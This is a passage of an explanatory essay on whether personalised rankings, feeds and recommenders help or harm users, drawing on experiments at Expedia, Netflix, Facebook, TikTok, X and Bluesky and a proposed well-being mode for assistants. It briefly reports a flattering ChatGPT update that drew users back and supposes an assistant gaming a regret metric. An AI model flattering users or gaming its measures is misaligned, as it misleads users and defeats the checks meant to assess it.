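Even if people's choices perfectly reflect what they want, personalisation can leave them worse off once sellers react. Suppose a skier values a hotel by the slopes at $120 a night and one in town at $100. If a booking site shows her both, the hotel by the slopes can charge at most $20 more than the one in town without losing her. If the site shows her only the hotel that suits her best, that hotel can charge up to $120.

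Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, used searches and bookings on the travel site Expedia to estimate how personalised hotel rankings affect consumers. With prices fixed, the most personalised ranking raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion a year at Expedia's 2013 size. But when hotels in the model could change their prices, consumer surplus fell by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotels' profits rose by 4.9%, but consumers lost almost twice as much as the hotels gained.

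Every guest in this model pays the higher price, including those who got no better match, so personalisation has a negative externality. But Kaye simulated the price rises and did not observe hotels raising their prices after Expedia personalised its lists. The result depends on whether he modelled the hotels' costs and competition correctly.

Carnegie Mellon University reports that its researchers reached a similar conclusion when they studied sellers that set prices by algorithm. They found that personalised rankings may not benefit consumers even if everyone pays the same price.

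Personalised pricing differs in who gains and who loses. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017) used a pricing experiment at a large digital firm to estimate the effects of charging each customer an individual price. More than 60% of customers would pay less than under a single price, but customers as a whole would be worse off.

### What Netflix measured

Netflix charges a monthly fee and nothing extra for each film, so there is no price from which to calculate α. Its researchers measure viewing instead of surplus.

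Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model to the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They then estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method ten years earlier | −4% |

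Matrix factorisation predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what. To check the model, the team showed people more or less of certain categories and measured which titles gained viewers when others lost them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

The team also asked why people watch what Netflix recommends. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, but this accounts for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between people who get the recommendation and people who don't. About half of the difference comes from Netflix recommending titles to people who were already likely to watch them. The remaining 42% comes from picking people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. They could be people who would love a film they had never heard of, or people who are easily led. Zielnicki and colleagues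 say they can't make precise claims about the value to users, because their model doesn't specify why a recommendation works.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, direct experiment at Netflix. It compared two groups drawn from 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the value of two months of improvements to the recommender, not the value of personalisation as a whole.

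| Outcome | Effect of the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs up | +0.57% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.37% is 13 seconds. But Netflix makes such improvements continually, and the team calculates that these two months produced about 5% of the model's estimated gain over the previous ten years.

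People found more titles that they stuck with or liked, but the average title they played was no better, and the share of plays that earned a thumbs up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the new recommender improved some choices and also led people to play a few extra titles they liked less. An economist would normally count those extra plays as a small benefit, since people chose them freely. In the two-selves model, they could equally be plays that people would not have wanted on reflection.

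The updates moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles and increased viewing of the least popular half of the catalogue very little. People with very unusual tastes therefore probably gained less than people with moderately unusual ones. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project, and they did not ask subscribers in either study whether their evenings had improved.

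### Measuring habit and self-control

If people watch or scroll more than they would like, there should be evidence of it besides the viewing itself. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2022) looked for it among about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The researchers tracked the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and gave randomly chosen participants one or both of two offers.

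The first offer paid people to use these apps less. They earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 per hour given up. They used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than people without the offer. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. People with no habit would have returned to their old level of use immediately, so current use depends partly on past use.

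The other offer, which paid nothing, was a tool that let people set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. A person who expects to use their phone exactly as much as they want has no reason to restrict themselves tomorrow, so setting a limit that binds suggests that a person expects to give in to temptation. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The payments also help to estimate the strength of temptation in dollars. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes corresponds to about $1 an hour. People without limits behaved roughly as though someone were paying them $1 for every hour on their phones.

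Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of use. This is higher than the 16% reduction from the limits because people could override the limits and because giving in to temptation builds a habit that raises later use. The study also found little of the foresight that the economic theory of addiction assumes, since people who knew that payments were coming did little to cut down beforehand.

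The 31% figure depends more on the model than the reductions in minutes do. Some people may also have set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers, although neither motive would explain well why the effect lasted 12 weeks. The participants volunteered for a study of phone use during the first months of the pandemic and may have been unusually keen to cut down. The estimate also doesn't isolate the part of the problem that comes from personalisation, since it includes web browsing and would include time spent on a chronological feed.

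### Paying people to leave

A more drastic approach is to pay people to give up a platform and see how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100 and the average was $180. By the usual reasoning, this amount is their consumer surplus, since Facebook charges them nothing. Multiplied by the number of American users, it comes to tens of billions of dollars a month.

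The researchers then randomly chose which of the people willing to accept about $100 would leave. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news but reported being slightly happier, scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who left would score higher than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 52.5% of the time.

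People asked for $100 to give up Facebook even though, on average, it was making them feel slightly worse. They may value news and contact with friends for reasons that a happiness survey doesn't capture. They may also misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. The second explanation has some support, because people who had left Facebook for the experiment used it less for weeks afterward and asked for up to 14% less to stay away for another month. Even after that drop, they still asked for most of the original $100.

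A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Both experiments covered the last weeks of an American election campaign, when Facebook may have been more unpleasant than usual.

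### Worth using, but worse than nothing

These experiments remove one person from a platform while that person's friends stay, so part of what the person loses is the company of those friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, therefore asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together. The study used real money, and each choice had a chance of taking effect, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

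Users needed to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other users stayed. But they would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

The answers are consistent because the alternative to using the app differs in each case. In the table, a month in which nobody at the university uses the app has a value of zero, and the other values are calculated from the averages.

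| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone else uses it and the student does not | −$87 | −$57 |

A student can choose only between the second and third rows, and using the app is clearly better. Because everyone makes that choice, they all end up in the second row, though they would have preferred the first. Each person who uses TikTok makes being off it worse, because there is more to miss. Students without accounts also felt this, and would pay an average of $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

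By this measure, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed. Each student already prefers using the app to quitting while others stay, so neither better self-control nor a perfect measure of their considered preferences would help. They would have to quit together. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) calls this a "participation trap" and describes a related "popularity trap" among people who stay. When users post a more popular opinion than the one they hold, their real opinion disappears from the site, and they have to read more posts they disagree with.

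Students may like the novelty of a month away with their whole university, and they might pay less for a permanent ban or ask for compensation. They could also have moved to other apps together, so the figures don't describe a world without social media. College students are probably more afraid of missing out than most adults, so the result may not apply to a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group.

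### The estimates side by side

Most of these results can be put in dollars per person, though some require a rough calculation. For self-control problems, the loss depends on how much people overuse the apps and how little the extra time is worth to them. If people overuse the apps by 22 minutes a day and temptation is equivalent to $1 an hour, the loss rises from almost nothing for the first minutes of overuse to $1 an hour for the least valuable minutes. That averages about 50 cents an hour, or $5 over four weeks. If self-control problems cause 31% of use, the same method gives a loss of about $20.

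| What is being valued | Dollars per person |
|---|---|
| Wayfair using a shopper's full browsing history instead of seven days of it | +5 |
| Personalised hotel list, per $200 of bookings, prices fixed | +4.60 |
| Personalised hotel list, per $200 of bookings, after hotels change prices | −10 |
| Four weeks of Facebook, if the user would leave alone (median) | +100 |
| Four weeks of TikTok, if the user would leave alone | +59 |
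| Four weeks of TikTok, if everyone would leave | −28 |
| Four weeks of Instagram, if the user would leave alone | +47 |
| Four weeks of Instagram, if everyone would leave | −10 |
| Four weeks of overusing phone apps | −5 to −20 |

Other people's use of social media affects its estimated dollar value more than self-control problems do. Allowing for overuse lowers the value of the apps by at most $20, whereas asking users about leaving together instead of alone lowers the value of TikTok by $87. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different apps and people. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which inflates the figures for leaving alone.

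Only the first three rows are about personalisation. The others value a whole platform, including friends, messages and event invitations, so Facebook's $100 and TikTok's −$28 don't show whether ranking helps or harms users. To value the ranking, researchers could randomly assign people to a personalised or a chronological feed for a few months, then ask both groups how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform. The experiment on X's feed used a similar design and found no measurable effect of the algorithm on well-being, but it did not ask people to put a price on the feed.

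### Why a shop is not a feed

People think about a sofa before paying for it, as they do with Sunstein's law book, so revealed preference works fairly well. They can also return it, so the shop can learn when it has matched them badly. Hardly anyone buys a sofa to avoid being excluded by their friends. The main risk to shoppers is that sellers raise their prices.

The benefit of personalisation also depends on whether supply is limited. In *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, a public ranking can't raise average welfare when supply is limited, because it sends everyone after the same few hotel rooms and only changes who gets them. Personalised recommendations can raise it by sending people to different rooms. Films don't run out, so a public list of good films helps everyone who shares the common taste, and personalisation adds only what it improves on that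 list.

Netflix viewers choose a few times an evening and can abandon a dull film after ten minutes. Because the monthly fee is fixed, a studio can't charge more for a film that Netflix has matched to the right audience, so the effect Kaye describes in hotels can't arise in the same way. But another episode at midnight costs nothing extra, so viewers can act on impulse more easily than furniture shoppers can. The monthly bill gives subscribers a regular reason to ask whether Netflix is worth it.

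A social feed has no price, and a user may make hundreds of small choices in an hour, many of them by pausing. Its value to each user also depends on who else is there and what they post. A feed can therefore match posts to people as well as Wayfair matches sofas to shoppers and still leave its users worse off as a group.

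## Tests of other objectives

Companies could use something other than immediate reactions to rank posts and train assistants, and researchers have tried several alternatives on real feeds. Most of these researchers used a browser extension that reorders a platform's posts before they appear on the screen. This doesn't require the company's permission, but it works only in a browser, not in phone apps, and mostly on posts that the platform's algorithm has already picked.

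### Ranking by chosen values

Epstein and colleagues used a list of 19 values to show that X's feed conflicts with what its users care about. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues turned the same list into a ranking formula. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The formula multiplies each score by the slider setting for that value and adds the results to get the post's total.

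If Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a friend's photo that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets a total of 4. A provocative post that scores 1 for caring and 5 for power gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Neither total depends on how likely she is to reply.

The team first tested whether people could tell that such a feed reflected a value. They showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to the user, and asked which contained more of that value. People chose correctly 76.1% of the time. They were right 90% of the time when the feed was ranked by caring, but did no better than chance when it was ranked by not upsetting others.

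In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and later tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. Those who moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several succeeded 61.5% of the time. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. If people either recognised their feed or guessed, those who moved several sliders recognised it in only about a quarter of trials. This is a weak result for a tool meant to give people control, because people who can't see what a setting does will struggle to correct it.

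The new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06 on average, where 1 means an identical order), so adopting it would be a drastic change. Each person used the system in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether people would come back to such a feed or how much time they would spend on it. A company could limit any loss of engagement by adding predicted engagement to the sum as one more item.

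### Pushing hostile posts down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measured how one kind of content affected people over several days. A language model flagged political posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Before the experiment, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

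The trial took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their normal feed, flagged posts were moved far down the feed for some participants and extra ones were added for others, in both cases for a week. Each group had its own control group.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the trial (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
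| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The two sets of results nearly mirror each other, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both intervals for warmth come close to zero. The change in mood did not show up in the survey after the trial. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who took no part in the study, says the effects might fade or build up over time.

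The effect on engagement is less clear than it first seemed. The preprint reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. But people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, against 4.96% in their control group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those drops of 16% and 38% would matter to a company if they were real, but the trial was too small to tell. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science*, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

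### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial on more platforms. Around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans used either the normal ranking or one of five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. The organisers invited researchers to submit algorithms, chose three with help from a panel of experts, and added two of their own.

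| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where, for example, a liberal takes a conservative position | Not significant |
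| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' voters would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Polarisation here means disliking the other party more than one's own. Across all five algorithms it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. A random person with one of the new feeds would be less polarised than one with a normal feed about 50.8% of the time. Part of the fall came from people liking their own party less, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

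The result could be due to chance, because the team tested ten main outcomes. Even if none had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one crossing the usual threshold of significance. But the estimate was negative for all five algorithms, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

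People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* presents this as evidence that platforms have not always found the best trade-off between profit and the public good, because X could apparently have had a little more of both. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X was different.

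Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, so the longer time they spent on X doesn't show that they liked the new feeds. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is depressing, that people dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that the algorithms may have replaced posts that people valued. The version that moved insults down had no significant effect on experience, so it looks like the best of the five for users.

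The effects would probably be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm. The extension didn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less hostile may also share less hostile material. Writers and politicians would have a reason to change what they post, an effect that trials on individual users can't detect. The team is now building feeds of this kind for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds for its users.

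Bluesky's openness has already let researchers run a different kind of test, in which they built every algorithm they compared. In an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans were split between three feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one used a new algorithm that showed fewer posts with moral, emotional or partisan content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that after the election, the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one. Users of the engagement feed also became worse at judging what other people consider normal, while people had a positive experience with both alternatives.

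### Surveys, quality ratings and return visits

Platforms can also rank posts using signals that don't come from engagement, such as surveys. A company asks a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. In Ana's original example, the provocative post scores 0.52 and the photo 0.20. If the model predicts a 60% chance of a "yes" for the photo and 20% for the provocative post, adding that prediction to the score with a weight above 0.8 puts the photo first. Someone still has to choose the weight, but the prediction it applies to is based on opinions people gave after seeing a post.

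Surveys also helped Facebook see that it should stop rewarding posts for drawing angry emoji. That change removed a bad signal but did not make survey answers the system's goal.

Quality ratings rely on the judgement of people other than the user. Add News is a test of this approach, since its 95 sources came from experts' ratings of news organisations. It was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but didn't, though it reduced polarisation. It also made people's experience worse.

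The third signal is whether people keep coming back over months. Stray and colleagues note that industry experience suggests users take about three months to adjust to a change. A two-week test can therefore mislead in either direction. Return visits should help detect clickbait but not flattery, since people in OpenAI's trial came back more often to the flattering version of ChatGPT. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that engagement-ranked feeds retain more users than chronological ones, so a company that judged feeds by retention might keep ranking by engagement. They add that platforms often let engagement dominate the final decision on what to launch, whatever else they measure.

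### A well-being mode for AI assistants

An assistant could challenge its user in a way that no feed can. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next answer. They define well-being as how far a conversation supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over time. The conversation itself may be unpleasant, just as training can be painful for an athlete who is still glad of it.

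The proposal would change three things about how assistants work:

- **The period that counts.** The company would ask later about clarity, regret and progress towards the user's goals, and judge whole series of conversations instead of single answers.
- **The people who count.** It would add limits on harm to others, and check whether the assistant challenges some groups of users more than others.
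- **The role.** The user could choose a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks with them or a *coach* that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

The main technical difficulty is working out which answers contributed to an outcome that appears much later. Suppose that after a month, 60% of people using the ordinary mode say they have made progress with their problem, compared with 65% of those using the well-being mode. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, a company would need replies from about 1,500 people in each group, which is easy for a service with millions of users even if only one in ten replies. But someone who had 40 conversations that month gives a single reply covering all of them, which doesn't show which answer helped. Delayed outcomes are therefore much better suited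 to choosing between two finished models than to training a model on individual answers.

A company could get around this by training a second model to predict the later outcome from a conversation, or by asking people to rate an answer once they know what came of it. Hindsight ratings would penalise bad advice that sounded good, provided its effects had appeared by then. Coding assistants already have a delayed signal in live use. Cursor, for example, can check whether an edit stays in the user's code. Advice about a marriage has no signal that is as easy to collect, and people whose marriages ended may be the least likely to provide hindsight ratings.

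### Who decides what is good for the user?

The most common objection to this approach is that it is paternalistic, because a company would be deciding how people ought to live. Anderson and colleagues accept the danger and warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance. They respond that users consent to the guidance, since they turn the mode on, know its purpose and can ignore its advice. People also hire coaches and therapists who tell them things they don't want to hear, and few people would call that paternalistic.

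This is a good answer for people who choose the mode, but it leaves out those who may need it most. Anderson and colleagues describe users who developed delusions over days of conversation with an assistant that kept encouraging them. Someone in that state is unlikely to turn on a coaching mode. A company would have to choose between respecting the user's setting and overriding it to protect them. Overriding it really is paternalistic, though many people would accept it in an emergency.

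Reranking is more exposed to the objection than the well-being mode is. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. They had agreed to take part, but a platform that reranked posts for everyone by default would change people's political feelings without their knowledge. Cass Sunstein, the law professor who likes recommendation algorithms, defines manipulation in the Harvard Gazette as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Hidden reranking for a good cause could meet that definition. The researchers had a related concern about censorship, and one of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that this was why they didn't remove any posts.

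Defenders can reply that some ranking is unavoidable and that engagement ranking also changes people's feelings, as results from the group with more hostile posts showed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present feed is neutral, but it doesn't settle which ranking a company should choose. The same tool can promote obedience as easily as tolerance, so users or independent bodies would need some say over the settings.

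### Gaming, aspirations and competition

Another objection is that any measure of welfare is a proxy, so people and models will learn to exploit it. If a classifier rewards compassion and reasoning, a politician can learn to express contempt in a calm, thoughtful tone. An assistant judged by users' regret could lower it by teaching them to expect less of themselves. Researchers have proposed penalties for changing users' preferences in this way, but have tested them only in simulation.

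The objection is right that any measure can be gamed once a system trains on it hard enough, but some are harder to game than others. Someone's progress over six months is harder to fake than a thumbs up is to win. A company can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as an independent check. OpenAI's live trial of its flattering update was not an independent check of this kind.

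Stated values may also be aspirational. People may say they want posts about nature and tolerance, then find them dull and go back to celebrity gossip. In the slider experiment, people's settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to a survey of their personal values, so most of them didn't simply copy their ideals into their feed. Seeing the feed change as they moved the sliders may have discouraged aspirational settings. But they used the sliders for only one session, and an aspiration is easy to keep up for that long. When researchers ranked Twitter posts by users' stated preferences, the feed became less hostile but possibly more of an echo chamber.

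A person who asks for a calmer feed but keeps returning to gossip has two conflicting wants. A ranking based only on clicks ignores the request, so a setting that the person can change back respects both wants better.

The last objection is that a company that gives up engagement may lose users, and the advertising revenue they bring, to rivals that don't. The evidence so far suggests that modest changes cost companies little. One piece of evidence is the increase in time on X. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* also describes a test in which Meta cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people, with no effect on the time they spent on Facebook.

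But a loss that seems small to a researcher may matter to a company. Participants in the trial of hostile posts spent an average of 44 minutes a day with X open. Nineteen seconds is 0.7% of that, and a similar loss would be nearly twice the 0.37% that Netflix gained from two months of improvements. None of these trials measured revenue, and none tested what happens when users can move to a rival that still ranks by engagement. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm raised engagement. Abandoning engagement ranking altogether would therefore probably reduce engagement more than adjusting it would. Rules that bind every company would remove the disadvantage of going first, and so would giving users the choice.

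### Settings and collective action

Most platforms already have some controls, such as X's "not interested" button, and Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that others have built. In the Harvard Gazette, Emily Weinstein argues that young people need more control over their algorithms and shouldn't have to resist platforms' designs on their own. But more settings may not be enough. In a test with 19 sliders, some people who could move all of them complained of too many options, and others who could move only two or five found it hard to choose which ones mattered.

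Users can also try to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

They use a model to explain why this can work. A recommender fills the gaps in its data by looking for patterns in ratings, and with limited data it finds only the strongest ones. Suppose 90 people each give ten popular books a rating of 1, ten other people give a single niche book a rating of 1, and all other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of 1s in it, which is 30 for the majority and about 3.2 for the minority. If the system can detect only patterns stronger than 5, it misses the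 minority's taste and recommends popular books to everyone.

Now suppose 30 members of the majority help by rating the niche book 0.9. The second pattern's strength rises to about 5.1, and the system starts recommending the niche book to the people who want it. With only 20 helpers, the strength would reach 4.7 and the recommendations would not change. If the helpers rated the book above 1, the system would recommend it to them as well, in place of the popular books they prefer.

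Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea by altering records from the book site Goodreads and training a recommender on them. Recommendations for the niche readers improved greatly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real campaign could expect to recruit. The platform can benefit too, because the helpers' extra activity counts as engagement. The same method would work for bots or for a group trying to bury a book, so a platform that made collective action easier would also make sabotage easier.

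### The right to switch personalisation off

The law can give individuals a way out that doesn't require them to coordinate. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This limits the data a ranking can use, but not its objective. For example, a list of the most-liked posts in a country uses no profile of the reader but still favors whatever provokes the most reactions.

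In 2026, Australia's government proposed a broader right called "my feed, my way". The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* reports that platforms would have to let people opt out of the algorithm and see mainly updates from friends, family and pages they follow. The planned law would also allow fines for companies that fail to protect under-18s from pornography, bullying and posts that encourage eating disorders.

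Perhaps few people would use such a right. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. A similar share of participants in the X experiment, 24%, were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began. Low uptake could mean that most people are happy with personalisation, or it could reflect people's tendency to keep whatever setting they start with. Offering new users the choice with no default would help to separate the two explanations.

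Users who opt out of an algorithmic feed won't necessarily get a better one. Facebook users with a chronological feed saw more political content and more posts that Meta's software classified as untrustworthy, whereas on Bluesky the chronological feed was less contentious than the engagement-ranked one. Opting out also may not undo the algorithm's earlier effects, since people's political opinions did not shift back when researchers switched off X's algorithm.
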